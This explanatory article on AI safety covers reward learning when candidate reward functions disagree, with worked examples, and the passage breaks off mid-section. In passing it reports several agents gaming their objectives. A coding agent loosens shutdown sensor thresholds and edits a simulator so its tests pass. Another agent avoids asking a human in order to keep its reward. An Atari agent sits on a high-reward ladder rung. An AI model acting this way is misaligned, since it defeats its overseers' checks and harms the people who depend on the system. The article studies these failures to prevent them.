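# Avoiding catastrophe under the true reward when candidate reward functions disagree

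## What the requirement says, and why averaging does not meet it

In reward learning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, a system works out what people want from evidence such as demonstrations, comparisons between outcomes or corrections, instead of receiving a complete objective from a programmer. Several accounts of what people want usually fit the evidence about equally well, and they can imply different actions in a new situation.

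One safety requirement is that the system must not take an action that is catastrophic on the correct account of what people want, even when the other accounts favour that action and are together far more probable. No single paper states the requirement in these words. Its parts come from work on reward inference, robust planning, bounds on harm, asking for help, and ensembles of reward models (several learned models that score the same behaviour).

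### States, policies and candidate rewards

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward function out of the process. That suits the problem well, since an agent can know exactly how the world works without knowing which states are good.

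The true reward is the reward function that correctly scores what the people concerned want. The agent doesn't know which function that is, but it has a set of candidate rewards that its evidence leaves open. Each candidate has a posterior weight, which is the probability the agent gives it after seeing the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir use an expert's behaviour as the evidence. They assume the expert picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}$, where $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the best long-run total still available under reward $R$ after that action, and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Bayes' theorem then turns prior probabilities into posterior weights. A proxy reward is any single reward function that somebody wrote, or a learning procedure produced, to stand in for the true one.

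### When an action counts as catastrophic

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that people would not accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly defines behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Both definitions capture the idea, but neither provides the point of comparison and the limit needed to calculate anything.

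*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe using two baselines. The upper baseline is the best performance available to an agent whose policy contains no information about the world or the true reward, which they regard as useless but benign. The lower baseline is the performance that results when a very capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. Performance below a threshold between the two counts as catastrophic. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and the upper baseline is the grid's performance under its current human operators. The agent's proxy reward is based on the number of outages and passed simulation tests, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator to keep the tests passing. This lowers the outage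 count but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The comparison has to happen under each candidate reward separately. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a version of this for an agent that is uncertain about the values of the others it affects. Its method compares the resulting state with the starting state under each possible value function and counts only losses, so a gain under one function can't cancel a loss under another. It then multiplies each loss by the probability of its value function and adds the results, so a loss of 100 under a function with probability 0.05 adds 5 to the total.

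Put together, these pieces give a usable definition. Fix a safe default action $d$ and a limit $c$. Action $a$ in state $s$ is catastrophic under reward $R$ if

$$Q^*(s,d,R) - Q^*(s,a,R) > c,$$

or if it does damage that the default would have avoided and that nobody can put right. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" for such damage, because people can adequately repair some errors that they cannot reverse.

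### The requirement

The requirement now reads:

$$\text{for every candidate } R:\quad P(\text{the agent ever takes an action catastrophic under } R \mid R \text{ is the true reward}) < \varepsilon .$$

The probability covers chance in the world, in the evidence the agent sees, and in the agent's own choices. Earlier work has proved guarantees of a similar form. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent, given an assumption about its class of world-models, causes no "unprecedented event" with probability $1-\delta$. A theorem in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) guarantees that an agent's accumulated cost stays within a stated limit, again with probability $1-\delta$, in every training episode. In that second result, the designers supply the cost function and the agent is unsure only how the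 world will respond. The requirement on candidate rewards is harder in this respect, because the agent is also unsure what counts as a cost.

The requirement limits the probability of catastrophe under every candidate. A requirement based on averaging would weight these probabilities by the posterior and keep only their average below $\varepsilon$. An agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe if a candidate of weight 0.05 is true could then pass at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It fails the actual requirement at any $\varepsilon$ up to 1, because its probability of catastrophe under that candidate is 1.

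The word "ever" also matters, because small risks add up over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) treats the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and maximises the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. An agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without one.

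### A shortcut, a detour and a wait

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a laboratory, take a detour around it, or wait outside. Three candidate reward functions are consistent with its evidence. A and B both reward fast delivery and differ only in how much. Under C, which is the true reward, the laboratory holds an experiment that the robot would permanently ruin by passing through.

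| Action | A (weight 0.60) | B (weight 0.35) | C (weight 0.05, true) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 8 | −100 | 3.8 |
| Detour | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If waiting is the safe default and the limit is 50, the shortcut is catastrophic under C, with a loss of 100, and no other action in the table is catastrophic under any candidate. An agent that maximises the weighted average still takes the shortcut, which averages 6 + 2.8 − 5 = 3.8, over the detour, which averages 3.6 and is acceptable under all three candidates. The other two candidates carry enough weight to give the shortcut the highest average despite the catastrophe under C.

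Averaging would avoid the shortcut only if its loss $L$ under C were greater than 104, because A and B contribute 8.8 to the shortcut's average and $8.8 - 0.05L$ has to be less than 3.6. If C's weight dropped to 0.01, with A and B sharing the rest in the same proportion, $L$ would have to exceed about 555. The less weight the agent gives the true reward, the worse the catastrophe has to be before averaging avoids it.

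Whether averaging is safe also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Theorists commonly bound rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir do. If no candidate may score anything below −100, then C can never reach 104, and no catastrophe will stop the robot. Without a bound, a far-fetched candidate with a weight of one in a million and a loss of a billion lowers the average by 1,000 points, enough to override the other candidates. Multiplying all of one candidate's scores by a positive constant doesn't change which action that candidate ranks highest, but it can change which action has the highest average. A person's behaviour may do little to determine the right scale.

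Low regret doesn't help either. Regret is the shortfall from the best action available. Under A and B the shortcut has none, and under C it falls 103 short of the detour, so its average regret is 0.05 × 103 = 5.15. The detour's is 5.35. A lemma in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this is no accident of the numbers: whichever policy has the best average value also has the lowest average regret. (Rules that look at the largest regret instead of the average one behave differently.)

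Learning theorists more often bound how regret accumulates over time, and show that the shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. Such a bound allows a single loss of 103, which comes to about 0.0001 a step when spread over a million steps. Damage that lowers the score forever would break the bound, but Plaut and colleagues point out that most algorithms with these guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when optimisation looks risky. The paper bounds regret relative to the best mentor, and adds a separate proof that the agent's optimising policy will not trigger any given simple-to-describe event until a mentor has done so.

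### How the disagreement drops out of the decision

Averaging over rewards gives the same policy as planning with one reward, the mean. Ramachandran and Amir's proof is short. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value from state $s$ is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states the policy visits, which they write as $V^\pi(s,R) = w(s,\pi)\cdot R$. The weights $w$ depend on the policy and on the world, and not on $R$. Taking the average over candidates therefore gives

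$$E[V^\pi(s,R)] = w(s,\pi)\cdot E[R],$$

and the policy that maximises the left side is the best policy for the mean reward $E[R]$. They present this as a convenience, and computationally it is one, since the agent can solve a single ordinary planning problem instead of juggling a whole distribution.

Averaging has a drawback for safety because it discards what the agent knew about the chance of a catastrophe before planning starts. In the delivery example, the robot plans with the mean rewards 3.8, 3.6 and 0. A robot whose three candidate reward functions all agreed on those scores would face the same planning problem and make the same choice, even though the first robot knew of a 5% chance of ruining the experiment.

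Better training does not recover what averaging loses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which generalises Ramachandran and Amir's result, describes a method for training a network on tasks with known rewards to predict the reward behind new behaviour. Under some compactness and continuity assumptions, the network's prediction converges to the posterior mean as training data grow, and the resulting policies converge to the highest expected return possible given the available behaviour. With the numbers above, a perfectly trained system of this kind takes the shortcut.

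The mean reward is also a fixed proxy reward, and Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information such a proxy must carry about the true reward if a fully capable agent is to stay above the catastrophe threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to identify a single safe outcome. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. This factor is large because most specific outcomes are out of reach, so the proxy has to rank a very long list of fallbacks correctly. For the coding agent, they suggest millions or billions of outcomes, at perhaps terabytes each. The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another or, in a second version, that outcomes fall into known groups with perfect generalisation within each group and none between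 them. Real preferences have far more structure than that, so the terabyte figure deserves little trust. The claim that a fixed proxy must score a great many outcomes correctly seems more reliable.

### When backing one candidate is a good bet

Stuart Armstrong (2019) gives a real defence of averaging in *When Goodharting is optimal*. ("Goodharting" comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In his example, a robot can move left or right one square per turn, or stay put. One candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for each turn in the left square, and the other gives 1 for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%. It does best on average by going left and staying there forever, as if the second candidate did not exist.

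Armstrong argues that this isn't a mistake, though it looks like one. Someone who only wants the robot in the right square, and who has to choose its decision rule before learning which candidate will get the larger weight, should choose to back the favourite. If both candidates are equally likely to get the larger weight, this rule gives an even chance of getting everything that person wants, while shuttling between the squares wastes turns in the middle. The person would object only after seeing the weights.

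The argument works only if the true reward has a fair chance of being the favourite, and Armstrong thinks it usually doesn't. Learned proxies tend to be too simple. If the learning process penalises complexity, even implicitly, the true reward starts at a disadvantage because of its exceptions and special cases. C is such a reward, since it has an extra clause about an experiment. In the extreme case, the true reward is not among the candidates, so no weighting can help.

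Diminishing returns also remove the reason to back only one candidate. Armstrong changes the example so that after $n$ turns in a square, the next turn there gives a reward of $1/(\log n + 1)$ instead of 1. Although this decline is very mild, the best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often, for any discount factor below 1 and any positive weights on the two candidates. He suspects that people fear the one-sided outcome because their own values have diminishing returns, so that twice the friendship would not make up for a world with no fun. An agent that treats such values as linear will give up too much of one good to get more of another. He adds that an agent will shift effort from candidates that are hard to satisfy to easier ones unless somebody puts them all on a common scale.

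The robot's choice also depends on how the candidates interact. If a compromise square gives a reward of 0.7 under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right one, the robot settles there, because the average reward is about 0.6, compared with 0.501 for going left. In another variant, the best square under the more probable candidate reduces the reward under the other by 0.1 per turn. The robot still goes there, and Armstrong says that a supporter of the less probable candidate would still have agreed to it in advance.

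That last case shows how his standard differs from the safety requirement. His standard is whether people would accept the gamble beforehand, while the requirement concerns what happens to them if they lose. The gamble seems reasonable when the loss is 0.1 a turn. It is much less obvious that anyone should accept a 5% chance of an irreparable loss for an extra 0.2 on average, and calculating with posterior weights cannot settle whether they should.

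Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's post, noted that the argument also assumes the agent can learn nothing more about the true reward. If the agent can learn more, optimising the mean as if it were final is almost always worse, and Armstrong agreed. In the delivery example, if the robot could learn the true reward by waiting one step, with no loss of reward, its expected reward would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 = 8.95, compared with 3.8 for the shortcut. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the general result: when the agent has some probability of learning the true reward at each step, the best plan balances average reward against keeping options open. This makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. If waiting reduced the robot's reward by more than 5.15 points, it would still take the shortcut.

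The agent also has to treat a question as a way to learn about the reward. In a gridworld from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent uses the equal average of two rewards until it asks a parent. Asking would switch its reward to the correct one, which would give it little, so it never asks. It heads for the prize that counts only under the wrong reward, expecting 4.9 but getting −0.1 under the correct one. An agent whose reward did not depend on whether it asked got 0.9.

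### Why doing nothing is not a solution

A robot that always waits meets the requirement in the table but is useless, so Christiano scores a learner on both the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe happens. Plaut adds that an agent that always abstains never learns which of the dangers it avoided were real. He also says that some situations call for taking a risk, and in those he would have the agent pass the decision to a supervisor.

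Waiting can also do harm. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* considers environments with a latent catastrophe, which may strike at any moment until somebody prevents it, so every delay adds to the risk. (DRL is delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand decisions to an advisor.) Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth candidate under which the parcel is urgent medicine, waiting scores −100, and the shortcut and the detour score 5 each. If waiting is the safe default, it never counts as catastrophic under the formula, because its loss against itself is zero. If the default is what a human courier would do, say the detour, waiting has a loss of 105 under the new candidate, and the shortcut still has a loss of 103 under C. Choosing a default therefore requires judging what is safe, and doing nothing is sometimes the wrong default.

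In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano has to assume that some policy never produces a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader commented that this assumption is somewhat strong. If the environment can do anything computable and the judge looks only at outcomes, then some environment produces the catastrophic outcome no matter how the agent behaves. The commenter suggested either limiting what the environment can do or judging the agent's actions as well as the results. Comparing each action with a default is a way of judging actions. A disaster that happens whatever the agent does lowers every action's score equally, including the default's, so it adds nothing to any action's loss relative to the default.

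## How candidate rewards come to disagree

The delivery robot's three candidate rewards rank different actions highest at the laboratory, although all three fit its training evidence. This can happen if none of its training buildings contained an experiment. B and C give the detour the same score, so suppose that C is B with an extra clause about experiments. In a building without experiments, a person with reward B and a person with reward C would behave identically, so the robot could not tell them apart by watching.

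More evidence of the same kind doesn't help distinguish two candidates that make it equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the ratio of their prior weights. If B starts out seven times as probable as C, it is still seven times as probable after a million more demonstrations in buildings without experiments.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

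A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data would leave several versions of it possible. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under several common kinds of data. They model each data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data. A learner that sees $f(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, cannot distinguish $R^*$ from any other $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$. The task is then to find every change to a reward that leaves the data the same. In their framework, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the current state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$.

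One such change is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along a path, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The total reward of every path from $s_0$ changes by this same amount, so the best choice stays the same.

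Candidate rewards can also differ by what Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, which raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose a robot can cross a storeroom, with a 10% chance of breaking something. One candidate gives the crossing a reward of 10 whatever happens. Another gives it 20 if nothing breaks and −80 if something does, which also averages 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. An expert would make the same choices in that storeroom under either candidate.

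Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of the noisy expert in Ramachandran and Amir's model determines the reward up to exactly these two changes. If the learner sees only samples of that behaviour, the reward of any step that cannot occur in training is also undetermined. A perfectly optimal expert reveals even less. In states it never visits, the reward can be almost anything that doesn't make going there the best choice.

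Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can narrow down the reward much further. Suppose people make random mistakes when comparing, but make fewer as the difference in value grows. Under the standard formula for such mistakes, unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every step that can occur in training. They would distinguish between the two storeroom candidates, because people could compare a crossing in which something broke with one in which nothing did. Comparisons without mistakes reveal less, since they give only the order of the outcomes. An agent that has learned only that a breakage is worse than a detour cannot decide whether to accept a 10% chance of a breakage to avoid the detour.

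This is a particular problem for catastrophes, because the size of a difference is inferred from how often people get a comparison wrong. If the formula's noise setting is 1, a difference of 10 produces one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons, and a difference of 100 produces practically none. No realistic dataset could distinguish a loss of 100 from a loss of 1,000. Yet the delivery robot, if it averages the candidate rewards, takes the shortcut when the loss under C is 100 and avoids it when the loss is above 104.

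### Why a small change can reverse the ranking

Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the agent stays in its training environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when the evidence comes from a noisy expert of the assumed kind, every reward that fits the evidence ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This holds only for the training environment's transition probabilities and discount factor.

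If the chance of a breakage in the storeroom rises from 10% to 20%, the crossing still scores 10 under the first candidate, but its average score under the second falls to 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0. If the detour scores 4 under both candidates, crossing was the better action under both in training, but now the detour is better under the second.

A change in the discount factor can also make candidates disagree. Suppose one candidate adds 900 to the original reward for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it on the next step, and a second candidate reverses the signs. If the discount factor in training is 0.9, the two terms cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and the same behavior is optimal under both candidates as under the original reward. With a factor of 0.95, the visit lowers the return by 50 under the first candidate and raises it by 50 under the second.

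Skalse and Abate prove general versions of both effects. They use a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and reaches its maximum of 1 when the rankings are opposite, as with $R$ and $-R$. If the transition probabilities in the new environment differ for even one action in one state, the rewards that fit the training evidence include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. Skalse and colleagues had earlier proved that the training evidence does not constrain the expected reward, in the new environment, of any action whose consequences have changed.

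These are worst-case results, and a tiny change in the environment causes a large loss only under an extreme candidate. If the chance of a breakage rises from 10% to 11%, the second storeroom candidate's score falls by only 1 point. For it to fall by 100, the candidate would have to score a clean crossing 10,000 points above a breakage. A learner that bounds rewards, or gives extreme ones little prior weight, excludes most such candidates. It has no comparable protection when the new environment contains something entirely absent from training, because an ordinary-looking candidate can then assign a large loss without contradicting any evidence.

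Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem about changed transitions no longer applies if rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state, although a learner may still be sensitive to changed transitions. Restricting the candidates in this way is safe only if the true reward has the same form. Another remedy is to collect evidence in several environments, since two candidates that agree in one may produce different behaviour in another. The delivery robot would learn a lot from a single demonstration in a building with an experiment.

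### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of the goal. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She considers maps with dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Her reward works well on those maps, so it is good evidence about what she wants for dirt and grass but poor evidence about what she wants for lava.

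The method starts from an assumption about designers: Alice is more likely to write a given proxy reward if it leads to behaviour that she would truly like in the training environment. To turn this into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a path $\xi$ by its features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of squares of each terrain that it crosses. A reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the path scores $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. Let $\tilde\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the paths that a robot would take in the training environment $\tilde M$ if it followed the proxy $\tilde w$. If the true weights are $w^*$, then

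$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big),$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards.

The robot knows $\tilde w$ and wants $w^*$, so it applies Bayes' theorem. For each candidate $w$ with prior probability $P(w)$,

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w)\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv,$$

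where $v$ runs over all the proxies Alice could have written. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ compares the proxy she chose with the alternatives. Without it, a candidate could gain weight merely by giving every path a high score.

The robot stays uncertain about lava because the training map has none. If one feature counts lava squares, that count is zero for every proxy, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and throughout $\tilde Z(w)$ and affects neither. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior, however confident the robot is about dirt and grass.

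Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ is expensive, since every value of $v$ requires solving a planning problem to find the behaviour it would produce, and there may be infinitely many values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each, and replaces the integral with a sum. They found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself in the sum. The other integrates over paths instead of proxies, using

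$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\big(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from her, and infers her reward from them. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from behaviour.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared robots that used either approximation with one that treated the proxy as the true reward.

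In two simple versions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. In the first, one of these was a lava feature that had never been active in training. In the second, the robot had two sensors that agreed on all the training terrain, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. Candidates that relied on one sensor explained Alice's proxy as well as candidates that relied on the other. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the robot that took the proxy literally.

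Real robots rarely have a ready-made feature for an unforeseen danger, so the researchers hid the terrain types in two harder versions. Each square produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The intended scores were 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sampled observations of these three terrains. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the scores to its outputs.

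Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava about as well with raw observations as they had in the simple versions, but every method did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because it had to classify each lava square as one of the three known terrains, and there was a fair chance that it would classify at least one as a target. Inference was harder because the classifier transforms the observations non-linearly before planning starts, so the method had to find linear weights that reproduced the training behaviour and also work out how uncertain those weights were. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear, so suitable weights were much easier to find.

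The experiments tested the inference together with a cautious planning method. The robots sampled candidate rewards from the posterior and chose paths that scored well under the worst of them, measured against a reference point the researchers had to choose. If the robots had averaged the candidates instead, they would have ignored their uncertainty about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

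### When every candidate misses the hazard

The robot can use disagreement to detect the danger of lava only if some candidate reward penalises lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a Lavaland in which the robot sees each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue. A reward linear in those three colour values probably cannot represent what Alice wants.

Suppose lava's colour is exactly halfway between the colours of a target and grass. A linear reward that gives the target 1 and grass −0.2 must then give lava 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Lava scores higher than dirt under every candidate that matches Alice's scores, so the robot crosses it without finding any disagreement. Even worst-case planning fails, because the worst of these candidates also gives lava 0.4. With 50 numbers per square, there is far more room for lava to differ from the known terrains in a direction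 that training did not constrain.

Choosing how broad to make the class of candidate reward functions involves a trade-off. In a narrow class, all the candidates may agree on something false, but a very broad class includes a candidate that heavily penalizes almost any unfamiliar action, and a robot that avoided every action heavily penalized by any candidate would hardly move. Likewise, disagreement within an ensemble of learned reward models warns of a hazard only if at least one model gives it a low reward. The training data can't show that the class is broad enough, because the data don't include the hazard.

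### Mistaking means for ends

Inverse reward design also assumes that designers' mistakes are independent, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to later work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study one such error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often choose things for what they lead to. Alice may pick vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, or she may dislike the taste and pick them to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which might keep serving her vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

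Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the future reward that the best policy can expect from there, measured relative to its long-run average. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, apart from a shift and a change of scale,

$$\hat r = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda V^*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. This looks like a mild error, because it rewards the agent for reaching states that people regard as progress.

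Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example in which this is disastrous. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through an instrumental state worth −1, reaches a goal state worth a large amount $M$, and then returns to the common state. It can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, but each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.

Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns a true reward of 99, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 instead of −1. Under the proxy, cycling earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 a step. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 a step, the worst average possible.

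Halving the error, so that the proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of 2, does not change the outcome, because staying there earns 2 per step and cycling earns 1. The agent goes back to cycling only when that reward falls below about 0.99, so an error of 2 points on a scale that runs to 100 is enough to produce the worst result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding but promising state is easy to occupy.

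The harm comes from rewarding the agent for being in a promising state. Potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$ also uses value, but it adds the value of the state the agent enters and subtracts the value of the state it leaves. With no discounting, staying in the same state then adds $V^*(s) - V^*(s) = 0$, and the best policy is unchanged.

The most common way of learning rewards from comparisons can cause conflation because it assumes that people judge a clip of behaviour only by the reward collected within it. If they also consider where the clip leaves the agent, the method learns the wrong reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals $V^*$ plus a constant, so $\lambda = 1$. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues point to agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained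 on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high.

This error is more troublesome than ordinary ambiguity because it can affect every candidate at once. If a learner interprets all its comparisons with the same wrong model of how people choose, its candidates may agree with one another while the true reward has almost no posterior weight. Other wrong models of behaviour carry a similar risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Their longer paper shows that a learner using the noisy-expert model can still recover the true ranking of policies if it is wrong about how noisy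 the expert is, but not if the model is wrong in any other way.

A learner could keep candidates from several models of choice, including one in which people look ahead. This would make the true reward more likely to be among them and reveal the disagreement about the top rung. However, the evidence may not settle which model is right, so the true reward could stay in the minority indefinitely. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier result that a learner cannot reliably infer both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single dataset by preferring the simplest combination.

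## Decision rules for candidates that conflict

Even if the true reward is among a learner's candidates, the agent must still choose one action, and averaging the candidates discards their disagreement. The main alternatives are the worst-case rule, conditional value at risk, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and minimax regret. All four keep the delivery robot out of the laboratory, but each fails after a fairly small change to the example.

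### Four rules at the laboratory

Under the worst-case rule, which many papers call maximin, the robot finds each action's lowest score across the candidates and picks the action whose lowest score is highest. That score is −100 for the shortcut, 3 for the detour and 0 for waiting, so the robot takes the detour.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of an action's lowest scores over a given fraction of the probability. For the shortcut, the worst 10% is half C, which has a weight of 5% and a score of −100, and half B, which has a score of 8, so the average is −46. The detour's average is 3, because it scores 3 under both B and C, which together have more than 10% of the weight.

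An older measure, value at risk, is the score at the edge of the worst fraction. At 10% this is 8 for the shortcut, since candidates with 95% of the weight give it 8 or more, and 3 for the detour. A robot using value at risk would take the shortcut, because the catastrophic score is below the edge, and how low it is doesn't affect the measure. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give this as one reason for preferring CVaR. Another is that finding the best policy for value at risk is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

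The third rule takes an action's average score and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary across candidates. The shortcut has an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of about 23.8, so with a multiple of two it gets −43.9. The detour's scores hardly vary, and it gets 2.6.

Under minimax regret, the robot works out how far each action falls short of the best action under each candidate, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The detour falls short by 6 under A, by 5 under B and by nothing under C.

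| Rule | Shortcut | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score (higher is better) | −100 | 3 | 0 |
| CVaR at 10% (higher is better) | −46 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations (higher is better) | −43.9 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 103 | 6 | 10 |

The worst-case rule and minimax regret do not use posterior weights, so they would choose the detour even if C had a weight of one in a million. The other two rules depend on the weights.

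### Scores need a common zero

Subtracting 110 from every score under A doesn't change A's ranking of the actions, but the shortcut now scores −100 under A, the detour −106 and waiting −110. These are now the three actions' worst scores, so the worst-case rule picks the shortcut. CVaR at 10% gives the same three numbers, and the mean minus two standard deviations also favours the shortcut. Minimax regret still picks the detour, because it compares actions under one candidate at a time and the 110 cancels.

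Demonstrations can't show where a candidate's zero should be, because they can't detect potential shaping, which is a shift of exactly this kind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the problem when they planned paths for Lavaland, and the appendix to their paper discusses some remedies. They score each path relative to a reference. If $w_i$ is the $i$-th sampled candidate, $\phi(\xi)$ the features of path $\xi$, and $c_i$ the score of the reference under that candidate, the robot follows

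$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i \big[w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) - c_i\big].$$

One possible reference is the starting state, with its score set to 0 under every candidate. The delivery robot then compares every option with waiting. A's scores return to 10, 4 and 0, and the robot takes the detour. With this reference, a robot moves only if some path scores higher than staying still under every sampled candidate, so it tends to stay still when the candidates disagree strongly.

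Another reference is the average features of the behaviour that the proxy reward produced in training. Suppose the delivery robot used to take shortcuts through rooms without experiments. That behaviour scores 10 under A and 8 under both B and C. Relative to it, the worst scores are −108 for the shortcut, −6 for the detour and −10 for waiting, so the robot takes the detour. This works because the reference comes from past deliveries that were quick and ruined nothing. If the designers used today's shortcut as the reference instead, the shortcut would score 0 under every candidate and the detour would score −6 under A, so the robot would take the shortcut and ruin the experiment.

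The third reference depends on all the paths the robot could take:

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\big(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi .$$

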